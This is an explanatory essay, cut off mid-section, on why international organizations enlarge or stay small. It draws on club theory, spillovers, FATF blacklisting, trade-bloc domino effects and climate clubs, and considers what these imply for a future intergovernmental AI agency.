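# Why international clubs enlarge or stay small, and what this implies for an AI agency

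## What an international club is and what determines its best size

An international club is an organization or standing arrangement of states whose members decide who else may join. Examples include the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Union (EU) and the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine. Some clubs have grown a great deal. The International Organization for Migration began by dealing with refugees in post-war Europe, went global in the 1980s and had 172 member states by 2019. The Nordic Council, by contrast, still consists of five Nordic countries. Political scientists and economists have long tried to explain this difference, which also matters for AI governance. If a few states founded an AI agency, meaning an intergovernmental body that would set, check or enforce rules for advanced AI, it could stay limited to its founders or take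 in most of the world.

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010 and found that most were either fairly small or close to universal. Only four had between 56 and 148 members in 2010. They distinguish general-purpose organizations, which have open-ended aims and unite peoples with something in common, from task-specific ones, which deal with one defined problem. The median general-purpose organization had ten members, while the median task-specific one had 110. Task-specific organizations also grew faster, adding about 1.3 members a year compared with 0.31 for general-purpose ones.

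Hooghe and colleagues explain the gap by a trade-off between scale and community. Adding a member greatly changes a small, like-minded group but barely changes a large, mixed one. A club that grows to a medium size therefore loses most of its common ground without gaining much reach. The growth figures need careful interpretation, however, because the number of states in the world rose steeply after 1950, so a global body could gain dozens of members without changing its admission policy.

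### Demand, supply and compliance from outside

People who ask why a club is large or small often confuse three separate questions: how many outside states want to join (demand), whether the members let them in (supply), and whether states that never join still follow the club's rules (compliance from outside).

A state's wish to join a club, the club's willingness to admit it, and the state's compliance with the club's rules can each occur without the others. In the early 1960s Britain wanted to enter the Common Market, the forerunner of the EU, but the French government under de Gaulle blocked it. The International Criminal Court sought global membership, but many states refused to join, and it had 112 members in 2010. *The Problem of Membership in International Organization* (Clark 1966) describes fishing organizations whose members regulated their catch while ships from non-member countries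 raided the same waters. Norway, by contrast, applies most of the EU's single-market law without belonging to the EU. A short membership list is thus weak evidence that a club is exclusive or that its rules have little reach.

### Accession rules and partial membership

Accession is the procedure by which a state applies, negotiates terms and becomes a member. The result is enlargement, the admission of new full members to an existing club. Accession rules differ in what the applicant must do and who can block its admission.

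The loosest membership rule is open accession. Many task-specific organizations admit any state that meets a simple written condition, most commonly membership of the United Nations. Under conditional accession, the applicant must first make domestic changes. The WTO requires candidates to bring key economic rules into line with its own, and NATO sets domestic political requirements and military standards. Kelley (2010), in *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations*, calls the open type a "convoy" and reserves "club" for organizations with strict entry criteria, a narrower use of the term than usual. A strict club can demand changes before admission, when the applicant still has something to gain by making them, while a convoy has to influence its members' behaviour after they join.

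Task-specific and general-purpose organizations also differ in how they vote on new members. Of the 44 task-specific organizations that Hooghe and colleagues studied, 31 admit members by majority. Of the 32 general-purpose ones, 28 require unanimity; the exceptions are the Arab League, the Organization of American States, the African Union and the Council of Europe. Under unanimity, admission tends to get harder as the organization grows, because each new member gains a veto over the next applicant.

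Written rules only partly determine who joins an international club. According to Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, states often leave these rules deliberately vague, and few organizations require a standard review of whether a candidate complies. In *Members Only*, an interview with the political scientist Christina Davis, Genieser compares such organizations to a golf club with hidden rules and sponsors, rather than a soccer team that picks players on performance. Vague rules and limited review let members favour their geopolitical friends. Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs* documents this pattern across more than three hundred organizations.

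Partial membership, such as observer, associate or partner status, gives an outsider some benefits without a full vote. Kelley counts associate status among the tools an organization can use before it admits a state. Partial membership lets the members share some of the club's benefits and ask for some compliance in return, without giving up control. It can also weaken demand for full membership, since an associate that already gets most of what it wants has less reason to make concessions for the rest.

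### Buchanan's theory of clubs

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan gave what became the standard account of how large a club should be. Economists already had theories of private goods, which one person uses up, and of pure public goods, which everyone can enjoy at once without getting in anyone's way. Most shared things fall between the two. A club good is a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders and share among themselves until crowding sets in. Buchanan's example was a swimming pool, which is too expensive for one household, affordable for several, and too crowded if the whole town uses it.

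Each new member of such a club pays part of the fixed cost, which lowers what the others pay, but also crowds the shared good, which makes it worth less to them. The club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from the extra crowding.

Suppose a facility costs 100 no matter how many states use it, the members split this equally, and crowding costs each member 1 for every state in the club. With n members, each member's total cost is 100/n + n.

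| Members (n) | Share of fixed cost (100/n) | Crowding (n) | Cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

Each state's cost is lowest, at 20, when the club has ten members. It rises to 25 at twenty members, and at a hundred members each state is no better off than if it had built the facility alone. The slope of the cost curve, −100/n² + 1, is zero at n = 10. More generally, with a fixed cost F and a crowding cost c for each state in the club, the best size is the square root of F/c. The best size therefore doubles to twenty if either the fixed cost rises to 400 or the crowding cost falls to a quarter of its former level.

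If new members cause no crowding, a club has no best size, because each one lowers the others' share of the cost and harms nobody. Buchanan wrote that for such goods "the all-inclusive club remains too small." By this reasoning, clubs that provide weather forecasts or technical standards should admit every state, while clubs whose benefits shrink as more members share them should stop growing early. An alliance with a fixed number of troops, for instance, must spread them along a longer border each time it admits a state on its edge.

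Among states, much of the crowding occurs in meetings. Of the 162 organizations that Clark counted in the early 1960s, 124 had thirty members or fewer. He suggested that beyond roughly this number, members can no longer meet and talk through their differences, so a larger body needs an executive council in which some act for all. Changes to decision rules can therefore raise the best size. In 1992 the states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, lowered what the example calls c by adopting "consensus minus one", which lets them act without the consent of a state that has grossly violated its commitments.

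Insiders and outsiders disagree about enlargement in the same example because an outsider has a strong reason to join, while members have a weak reason to keep it out. Suppose a club of ten admits an eleventh state that would pay 101 on its own. The new member's cost falls to about 20.1, a gain of nearly 81. Each of the ten existing members loses about 0.09, or 0.9 between them.

In the standard version of the theory, this does no lasting harm, because those left out form a second club just like the first. Forty states would make four clubs of ten, each state paying 20. That works for swimming pools, but less well when there is only one river to regulate or when a second club would be a poor substitute for the first. If only one club is possible and every state outside it pays 101, the total bill for all states is lowest when the club has about fifty members, five times the size that suits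 its members. Applicants could therefore compensate the members for the crowding and still come out well ahead, and demanding terms of accession are partly compensation of this kind.

### Members of unequal power

Buchanan worked out his diagram for identical people who share equally, and he said the theory does not apply where people join for the sake of company. States differ in size, wealth and aims, and some join for company, or at least for standing. So in a club of states, it matters which state joins next as well as how many members there are. Clark gave the extreme case of the Soviet Union joining NATO, which would have added a member to share the costs but left the alliance with nobody to defend against.

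Kelley argues more generally that additional members harm cooperation only to the extent that they make the group's preferences, capacities and beliefs more varied. Her main evidence is the EU, which continued to deepen its cooperation as it admitted more states. The EU is only one case, and it is unusually rich and well organized, but it is evidence against the idea that the number of members alone limits cooperation.

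The model also leaves out control, which matters far more to governments than to members of a swimming club. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, expect each member's control to shrink as numbers rise, and expect the states that contribute most to hold more of it. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give larger economies more votes, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have vetoes. A powerful founder may therefore prefer a club smaller than the one that would minimize its costs, because it would rather bear higher costs than be outvoted. With weighted votes or a veto, it can admit many more states with less loss of control. Such arrangements also last. Germany and Japan have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the Security Council.

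Two more of Buchanan's assumptions fail for states. He assumes that outsiders go without the pool but do not damage it, and that the members do not make outsiders worse off by opening it. States outside a club can damage the good it provides, and the club can also harm the states it leaves out. Much of the later theory deals with one or the other of these harms.

### What the rational design approach predicts

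Koremenos and colleagues began from the premise that states build institutions to solve particular problems, so an institution's shape should depend on the problem. They distinguish the number of states whose conduct matters for an issue, which is given, from the membership, which states choose. They offer three conjectures about membership.

The first is that membership becomes more restrictive as enforcement gets harder. This applies Buchanan's reasoning to cheating. If members can keep the benefits to themselves, a state must contribute to enjoy them, and the club can exclude states that would not. This works for alliance guarantees, which members can easily withhold, but not for protection of the ozone layer, which benefits every state whether or not it cuts its emissions.

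They also expect restrictive membership where states are unsure of one another's intentions. Entry conditions that require difficult reforms then serve as a test, because a state that means to cheat will not think the reforms worth making. If joining takes no effort, the other members learn nothing about a state from its decision to join.

The remaining conjecture, by contrast, is that membership becomes more inclusive as disputes over who gains most grow more severe. Two states that compare their gains may fail to agree at all. In a larger group, any one rival's advantage matters less, and a state that does badly against one partner can make up for it with another.

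Eight case studies in the same journal issue tested these and the authors' other conjectures. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, compared the results and found that the conjectures on uncertain intentions and on distribution held up, with two clear successes each. The conjecture on enforcement failed in all three cases that addressed it, though two of those failures were qualified. These numbers are small, and the contributors chose which conjectures to examine. In a study of treaties on prisoners of war, one of the cases that supported the distribution conjecture, wide membership helped because it showed that states accepted a common standard, which was not the predicted reason.

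Koremenos and colleagues note that states rarely expel one another from institutions, so the threat of exclusion does little to enforce the rules. They also give an example in which German factories dump chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream. Excluding Germany from a club for polluting would not affect the pollution. The Dutch need Germany in the club and may have to pay it to join.

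Whether a club enlarges therefore depends on more than crowding and cost. The main mechanisms differ in whose behaviour they change:

- Spillovers, the effects that one state's conduct has on others without their consent, move insiders, who want the states that harm them to join.
- The cost of exclusion, or what a state loses by staying outside, moves outsiders.
- Go-it-alone power, the founders' ability to gain from a club even if others stay out, moves outsiders, some of whom join although they preferred things as they were before.
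- Supplier logic moves insiders, who cannot withhold a sensitive good from buyers while a capable seller remains outside.
- Shifts in relative power move insiders. Founders who expect to decline have reason to fix the rules early, which is known as lock-in.
- Rival institutions move both: outsiders build them, and insiders then have to compete for members.
- Legitimacy deficits and rhetorical entrapment move insiders, who find it hard to turn away an applicant that appeals to their own stated principles.
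- Socialization, the process by which states take on a group's norms as their own, moves both.

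## Spillovers that a club cannot control without outsiders

States outside an international club can harm its members, which Buchanan's theory does not allow for. A country may shelter money that the members are trying to seize. Strict banking rules in the member countries can make this more profitable, because they drive dirty money to countries with lax rules. The founders then have a reason to bring outsiders under the rules, whether or not the outsiders want to join.

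### Adding spillovers to the cost example

In the earlier example, the members split a fixed cost of 100, crowding adds 1 to each member's cost for every state in the club, and the best size is ten. Now suppose there are forty states, and each one outside the club adds s to each member's cost. In a club of n members, each member's total cost is then 100/n + n + s(40 − n).

| Members (n) | Cost to each member, s = 0 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 |
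|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 51.25 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 | 42.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

Admitting one more state adds 1 in crowding but removes s in harm, so the net burden of a new member is 1 − s. The best size is therefore the square root of 100/(1 − s), up to the limit of 40. This is 10 states when s is 0, about 14 when s is 0.5, 20 when s is 0.75, and all 40 when s is about 0.94 or higher. Most of the growth comes at high values of s, so a moderate spillover justifies little enlargement.

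Spillovers also change who should pay for an admission. Without them, a club of ten loses slightly by admitting an eleventh state, so it can reasonably ask for concessions. At s = 1, the same admission saves the ten members about 9 in total, so it is worth paying the newcomer up to that amount. The Dutch are in this position in Koremenos and colleagues' river example. Even so, admitting more states only limits the members' losses. In a club of forty, each member bears a cost of 42.5, more than twice what it would bear in a club of ten if outsiders did no harm.

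The calculation assumes that a state stops doing harm once it joins. But a new member may ignore the rules it signed, or lack the trained staff to apply them. If joining ended only half the harm, a spillover of 1 would have the same effect on the best size as one of 0.5, and the club should stop at about fourteen members.

### Which goods need every state

The formula also assumes that harm adds up, so that each admission helps a little. For some goods a single outsider can undo the work of all the others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules by which separate contributions combine into a public good. Suppose three states contribute 2, 5 and 9:

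- For a weakest-link good, the amount available to everyone is the smallest contribution, here 2.
- For a summation good, it is the total, here 16.
- For a best-shot good, it is the largest contribution, here 9.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this distinction to problems between states. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because as long as the virus circulates in one country, all the others must keep vaccinating. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so a club of the largest emitters can achieve much of the result even if a small country stays out. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one state with a good enough rocket.

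Of the three, only weakest-link goods require every state to take part. Best-shot goods require one capable state, or a few that share the cost. But a reviewer of *Why Cooperate?* points out that states may still supply too little of them, because each capable government would rather let another pay.

The cost example gives a different answer for a club that protects a weakest-link good. Suppose each member suffers a fixed harm H as long as any state stays outside the rules. Admitting the thirty-ninth state does not reduce this harm unless the fortieth also joins. Whatever the value of H, the club should therefore either stay at ten members, at a cost of 20 + H to each, or admit all forty states, at a cost of 42.5 to each. Full membership is better once H exceeds 22.5.

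Weakest-link goods do give states less reason to free-ride, meaning to enjoy a good while others provide it. If the state contributing least cuts back further, it reduces the good for itself as well as for everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in laboratory games in which players moved in turn. As they had expected, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

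The result applies to states only if all of them want the good. A government that lacks the means to vaccinate its population may want to eradicate polio as much as any other, and money and nurses will help it. A small financial centre that earns fees from secret accounts gains from being the weakest link, so its neighbours have to change its incentives.

Few real goods fit the three rules exactly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treated the weakest-link and best-shot rules as extremes and studied the cases between them. For what he called a weaker-link good, low contributions do the most damage, but higher contributions elsewhere still help.

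### How the Financial Action Task Force reached outsiders

Money laundering, the practice of passing criminal profits through banks and businesses until they look legitimate, comes close to the weakest-link case. A launderer needs only one country whose banks don't check where money comes from, and can then move the money to stricter countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets the rules against it. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes global safeguards as "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures."

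The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded FATF with the President of the European Commission in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from using the financial system. They also invited eight other countries that, according to FATF (1990), had particular experience of money laundering or particular reason to worry about it. Within a year the sixteen members had agreed on forty recommendations for detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering, and in 1991 they began to monitor one another's progress.

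FATF's members admitted a limited number of states, mostly large or rich ones, although weakest-link reasoning, followed to the end, would have led them to admit every state. According to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), it had 28 members by 1992 and admitted no more until Argentina, Brazil and Mexico joined around 2000. South Africa and Russia followed in 2003, China in 2007, and India and South Korea around 2010.

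A candidate must be "strategically important". U4, a Norwegian centre for research on corruption, links this to a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. The test favours states that can contribute a lot, and leaves out many of the places where controls are likely to be weakest, such as very poor countries and small islands with many foreign accounts.

From 2000 the members put direct pressure on those places. FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes how officials from member governments compared the laws of 47 countries and territories with a list of 25 criteria. They sent each government a draft report and met its representatives to discuss their objections. FATF then published the names of those it judged non-cooperative, fifteen in 2000 and eight more in 2001. This blacklist served as a warning to banks, which could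 then check customers from a listed country more closely, charge them more or refuse their business.

Governments on the list reacted quickly. FATF issued it in June 2000, and by early October seven of the fifteen had passed new laws, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Not so non-co-operative now*. FATF still kept all fifteen on the list because it wanted to see the laws working. A year after the first listing, it removed the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama, as Zagaris (2001) reported in *FATF Removes 4 and Adds 6 Jurisdictions to the Non-Cooperative List*. By October 2006 the list was empty.

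Most of the 23 complied without ever becoming members. Russia, Israel and Indonesia did join, but only after complying. Russia and Israel, both on the first list, became members in 2003 and 2018 respectively. Indonesia was still on the blacklist in FATF's 2004 review.

FATF also built a permanent way to reach outsiders. Since 1993, governments have set up nine regional bodies on its model, covering areas such as the Caribbean, West Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Their members commit to FATF's recommendations and evaluate one another. Each regional body is an associate member of FATF, which gives the states in it a form of indirect, partial membership. Taking part is only loosely voluntary, because FATF puts a jurisdiction under review if it stays out of its regional body or does not allow prompt publication of its evaluation.

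As a result, FATF's rules reach much further than its membership. FATF now lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members. The whole network, including the regional bodies, had 205 jurisdictions in 2019 and, according to FATF (2026), still has over 200. So fewer than one in five of the jurisdictions committed to the standards belong to the body that writes them.

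FATF again has a blacklist, in a new form, alongside a milder "grey list" for jurisdictions that have agreed to a reform plan. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 of these in June. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which leaves 18. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the blacklist, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). None of these 21 jurisdictions is a FATF member in its own right, although Kuwait, on the grey list, belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is a member.

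### Compliance without membership

Strong spillovers give a club a reason to seek outsiders' compliance, but admitting them is only one way to get it. In the cost example with s = 1, a club that can control outsiders only by admitting them should take in all forty states, at a cost of 42.5 to each. Suppose instead that a club of ten can end the harm by evaluating outsiders, training their officials and pressing them to reform, and that this costs each member 0.1 per outsider. Each member's cost is then 20 for the club plus 3 for the thirty outsiders, or 23 in all. Such a club has almost no reason to grow, however much harm the outsiders would do if left alone.

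FATF's success at this is less clear than the number of committed jurisdictions suggests. By February 2019 FATF had reviewed 81 jurisdictions and publicly identified 69 of them, of which 44 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. These are FATF's own figures, and they measure reforms rather than reductions in money laundering. In October 2026 FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated as low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Reforms can also fail to last. Myanmar was on the blacklist in 2004, was off it by late 2006, and is now back on it. FATF complains of extensive fraud and online scams run from the country.

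Full membership would not necessarily have worked better. A vote in Paris would not give a poor country the investigators and bank inspectors it lacks. Membership has not ended the problem among the founders either. The United States estimated in 2015 that crime there generated $300 billion a year in proceeds, and authorities have penalized some of the world's largest banks for deliberately ignoring such money.

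FATF has also moved away from treating every weak country as an equal danger. Its earlier criteria already gave priority to reviewing countries with larger financial sectors, such as those with assets of $5 billion or more. In October 2024 it changed its listing criteria to relieve pressure on the least developed countries and focus on those that pose greater risks to the international financial system (FATF 2024). If one lax country could defeat all the others, the size of its banks would not matter. The change makes more sense if money laundering is a weaker-link problem, in which a small banking system can do only limited damage because very large sums would stand out there.

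Outsiders have gained some say in FATF without gaining votes. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica took part in its meetings as guests in October 2025 (FATF 2025), and in February 2026 the members agreed to give the regional bodies a greater voice. Kenya was on the grey list in June 2026, so a state can take part in meetings while FATF is pressing it to reform.

A club can exert this kind of pressure only if its members control something outsiders need, which for FATF is access to the large banking centres. A club without such leverage may have to find it in another field. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, examined whether states could tie trade cooperation to the supply of a public good such as a stable climate. Trade is a promising source of leverage because free riding is less of a problem there. However, their theory suggests that the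 link produces at best a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A government that doubts its trading partners will take part has little reason to take part itself.

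## How the costs of exclusion make outsiders seek membership

Spillovers give a club's members a reason to recruit other states. Outsiders may also seek membership themselves, because the club can leave them worse off. If members lower trade barriers among themselves, they buy more from one another and less from outsiders, a shift economists call trade diversion. Investors may build factories inside the club to secure access to its market. Members may also write product standards that suit their own firms, and outsiders must then meet those standards without having had a say in them. These losses make up an outsider's cost of exclusion, which usually rises with each new member because one more market begins to favour insiders.

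### Baldwin's domino theory

The economist Richard Baldwin built a theory of enlargement on this effect in *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993). In each country outside a trade bloc, exporters want to join but other groups resist, at first strongly enough to keep the country out. When the bloc admits a member or removes more of its internal barriers, exporters outside lose sales and press their governments harder, and the country closest to joining applies. Its entry makes the bloc larger, which raises the cost of staying out for the rest, and another country may follow.

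The main case is the European Community (now the EU) around 1990. Its richer neighbours belonged to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and already sold most industrial goods to the Community without tariffs. In 1986 the Community's members agreed that by the end of 1992 they would remove the remaining barriers among themselves, including border checks and conflicting product standards. EFTA's firms would not get this easier access. Five of EFTA's seven members applied to join the Community within three and a half years: Austria in 1989, Sweden in 1991, and Finland, Switzerland and Norway in 1992. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995.

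The timing fits the theory, but the Cold War was ending in the same years. Neutrality had been one of the main reasons Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out. The Soviet collapse weakened that reason just as the single market increased the disadvantages of staying out. Austria applied four months before the Berlin Wall fell, which suggests that trade mattered in its own right, but Finland waited until the Soviet Union had dissolved.

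The theory also depends on exporters lobbying harder after a loss than they did for a gain of similar size. *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?* (Baldwin and Jaimovich, 2010) offers a reason why they would. If a trade deal lifts profits above their normal level, new firms enter the market and compete the gain away, so lobbying for it is hardly worthwhile. Losses last longer because firms that have already paid for their factories are slow to close.

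Their model has three countries of equal size, A, B and C. Suppose that ordinary tariffs cause a foreign firm to sell half as much in each market as a local firm does, and that every firm starts with a profit of 100. If B and C sign a free trade agreement, the profits of A's firms fall to 90 before any firms enter or leave. An agreement with B would raise them to about 93, and a second one with C would restore them to 100. A's government, which had no reason to sign an agreement before B and C did, now has reason to sign with both.

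### A cascade in numbers

Suppose three states found a club. Each outsider loses 1 for every member, and joins when its total loss exceeds its cost of joining. The five outsiders have joining costs of 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 8.

| Members | Loss to each outsider | Lowest joining cost among outsiders | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | One state joins |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | One state joins |
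| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | One state joins |
| 6 | 6 | 5.5 | One state joins |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | Growth stops |

The founders attract only one state directly. The others join because of the states that joined before them. The last state to join gives up 5.5 to avoid losing 6, although it would have lost nothing if the club had never existed.

If the first joining cost is 3.1 instead of 2.5 and everything else is unchanged, the club stays at three members, because the loss of 3 that the three founders impose is too small to make any outsider join. Two clubs in almost identical circumstances can therefore end up with three members and seven, so a club's final size is weak evidence of how strongly outsiders feel its effects.

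Slightly deeper cooperation among members can restart the club's growth. If each member imposes a loss of 1.1 on an outsider instead of 1, the initial loss is 3.3 and the club again grows to seven. The single market may have had this effect on EFTA. Expectations can also restart growth. If the two outsiders with the lowest joining costs, 3.1 and 3.5, each expect the other to join, each compares its cost with the loss of 4 from staying outside a club of four, and both apply. When the lowest joining cost is 3.1, a club of three and a club of seven are therefore both stable, and which one emerges depends partly on whether governments expect one another to join.

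### Statistical tests of the theory

The first tests used the EU's enlargements. In a 1997 study, André Sapir estimated year by year how much trade the bloc diverted from non-members, and found that the estimates tended to jump shortly before an enlargement. Baldwin and Rieder (2007), in *A Test of Endogenous Trade Bloc Formation Theory on EU Data*, linked the diversion to each country's chance of joining. Baldwin and Jaimovich point out that this measure of diversion is not independent of the decision it is meant to explain, because membership itself changes trade.

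Later studies looked at pairs of countries across most of the world. Egger and Larch (2007), in *Interdependent Preferential Trade Agreement Memberships*, used data on 10,430 pairs at five-year intervals. In the published version, which covers 145 countries from 1955 to 2005, they report that existing agreements made a pair more likely to sign one of its own. They gave more weight to agreements among nearby countries. But neighbours may also copy one another or react to the same event, so a pattern based on distance cannot establish that lost trade was the cause.

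Baldwin and Jaimovich therefore measured the threat to each country's exporters. For each agreement between a partner and a rival, they multiplied the share of the country's exports that goes to the partner by the share of the partner's imports that comes from the rival. If the country sends 40 per cent of its exports to the partner and the rival supplies 10 per cent of the partner's imports, the agreement scores 0.04. If the country sends only 5 per cent of its exports there, the score is 0.005. They then added up the scores for all the partner's agreements.

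Baldwin and Jaimovich applied this index to 113 countries from 1977 to 2005. They fixed the trade shares at the start of the period, so that new agreements could not alter them, and controlled for the general tendency of agreements to spread among neighbours. Countries under a greater threat were more likely to sign, and they report in the published version (2012) that this held across different methods and samples. They found no support for a popular rival explanation, that governments turn to smaller deals because global trade talks move slowly.

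This is good evidence that the costs of exclusion create demand for trade agreements, but weaker evidence about clubs, because most of the data concern two countries signing a new agreement. A country seeking such an agreement needs the consent of one partner, whereas an applicant to the EU needs the consent of every member.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Trade diversion is usually a by-product of what members do for one another, but a club can also impose costs on outsiders deliberately. The Financial Action Task Force did this with its blacklist, though it sought compliance rather than new members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus designed a penalty that a state could escape only by joining.

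Nordhaus began with why climate treaties stay weak. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. A country with a tenth of the world economy bears about a tenth of that damage, so acting alone it would price its emissions at only $2.50 a ton. Two such countries gain by agreeing on $5, since each then takes account of the damage it does to the other. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, and it becomes more attractive to leave and still benefit from the others' cuts. In his calculation for identical countries, only coalitions of two or three are stable.

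Members of his climate club would set a carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. To test the design, he divided the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries such as the United States and China. He combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent. He counted a coalition as stable if no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

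With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At a target price of $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brought in every region, while at 1 per cent six stayed out. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. Six of the 44 combinations of price and tariff had no stable coalition, and membership cycled among several groups of similar size.

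Nordhaus uses the United States to show how incentives change, assuming a $25 target and a club that already includes all other high-income countries. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from a reward for members. By joining, the United States avoids a trade loss of $15.6 billion and gains $36.7 billion from taxing the remaining outsiders. A large buyer can profit from a modest tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business. Nordhaus estimates that with a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would benefit by $23 billion a year from being the club's only member. On these figures, a large economy could start the club alone, which would remove the problem of the first threshold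 in the cascade.

The $100 target fails because it makes the club more expensive to join while the trade penalty for staying out remains the same. The country that would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own must raise it by $22.50 to meet a $25 target. If damage is $100 a ton, that country would choose $10 and must raise its price by $90 to meet a $100 target, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. At moderate tariffs, so many regions stayed out of the $100 club that the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target.

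Some regions also responded to the penalty more readily than others. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the 40 combinations with a tariff, and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa's economy is very carbon-intensive, so it must pay for deep emissions cuts if it joins or pay tariffs on its exports if it stays out.

### Retaliation and trade law

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not respond with tariffs of their own. Hagen and Schneider (2021) allowed for such retaliation and found that trade sanctions make membership more attractive only if the coalition is already large enough, and less attractive otherwise. Members of a small club do much of their trade with outsiders, so retaliation can hurt them badly, while members of a large club trade mostly with one another. According to a summary by the Berlin School of Economics, sanctions work only if both Europe and the United States belong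 to the club. Even when sanctions enlarge the club, the damage to trade can leave the world worse off.

Penalties that provoke retaliation can therefore keep a large club together but are a poor way to start one. In other models, starting small is more promising. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a club of Nordhaus's type would achieve 33 to 68 per cent of the globally optimal emissions cuts, depending on whether the founders are the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. In all three cases, every country ends up complying. Adding carbon border taxes to existing tariffs, without using them to reward participation, would achieve only 3.4 per cent of the optimal cuts.

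Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would have a carbon tax of $110 a ton and a 50 per cent tariff on non-members, and would leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. Bringing in these fossil-fuel producers would require a lower carbon tax for all. Penalties can raise participation in both Bourany's model and Nordhaus's, but how harsh they must be differs widely. Bourany's tariff is five times the highest that Nordhaus tested.

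Nordhaus accepts the legal objection that trade rules do not permit such a tariff. His tariff would punish countries for how they produce goods, and it would fall equally on clean and dirty products. He advises against stretching existing exceptions to cover it and instead proposes "climate amendments" to trade law that would allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But under the WTO's founding agreement, changes to its core rules on equal treatment and agreed tariffs take effect only if every member accepts them, so the countries facing the penalty would have to consent to it. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example and warns that the danger to open trade could outweigh the benefit.

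### When exclusion costs do not enlarge a club

Exclusion costs have little effect if outsiders share in what the club produces. Suppose each member in the cascade costs an outsider 1 but also brings it a benefit of 0.4, as when a foreign firm can meet one common standard instead of several national ones. The net loss from three founders is then 1.8, so even the state with a joining cost of 2.5 does not apply. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no penalty for staying out, is an extreme case. The United States helped design it but never ratified it. When Nordhaus started his model from the original Kyoto coalition, every simulation ended with no coalition.

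A good substitute for membership limits what an outsider loses by staying out. In the example, the club stops at five members if an outsider always has an alternative that limits its loss to 4. In 1992 the Community and EFTA's members signed an agreement creating the European Economic Area, which offered access to the single market without a vote on its rules. Norwegian voters rejected EU membership in 1994, and Norway kept this arrangement. Swiss voters rejected even the Economic Area, and their government negotiated separate agreements with the EU instead.

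Finally, existing members may refuse to admit outsiders. In both Baldwin's cascade and Nordhaus's club, any state willing to meet the terms can enter. Baldwin and Jaimovich cite a 1996 model by Sang-Seung Yi in which global free trade is a stable outcome if membership is open, but not necessarily if existing members can veto newcomers. Firms inside a bloc profit when their foreign rivals face a tariff, and lose that advantage when the rivals' country joins. Pressure on outsiders can therefore lead more of them to apply without enlarging the club. Turkey applied to the Community in 1987, two years before Austria, and is still not a member. Since 1996 it has been in a customs union with the EU, which obliges it to follow the EU's tariffs on industrial goods without a vote on them.

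## Go-it-alone power and joining at a loss

A state may join a club to escape the costs of exclusion and still be worse off than before the club existed, like the last state to join in the cascade. Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) builds a theory of international institutions around this possibility. He accepts that states join voluntarily but denies that this means they gain.

Cafruny (2001), reviewing Gruber's *Ruling the World*, explains that Gruber was arguing against both main schools of international relations. Neoliberals study how institutions help states achieve joint gains, while neorealists begin with states' competition for power and security. Gruber thought both schools tend to assume that cooperation benefits every state that signs up.

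### How founders remove the old situation

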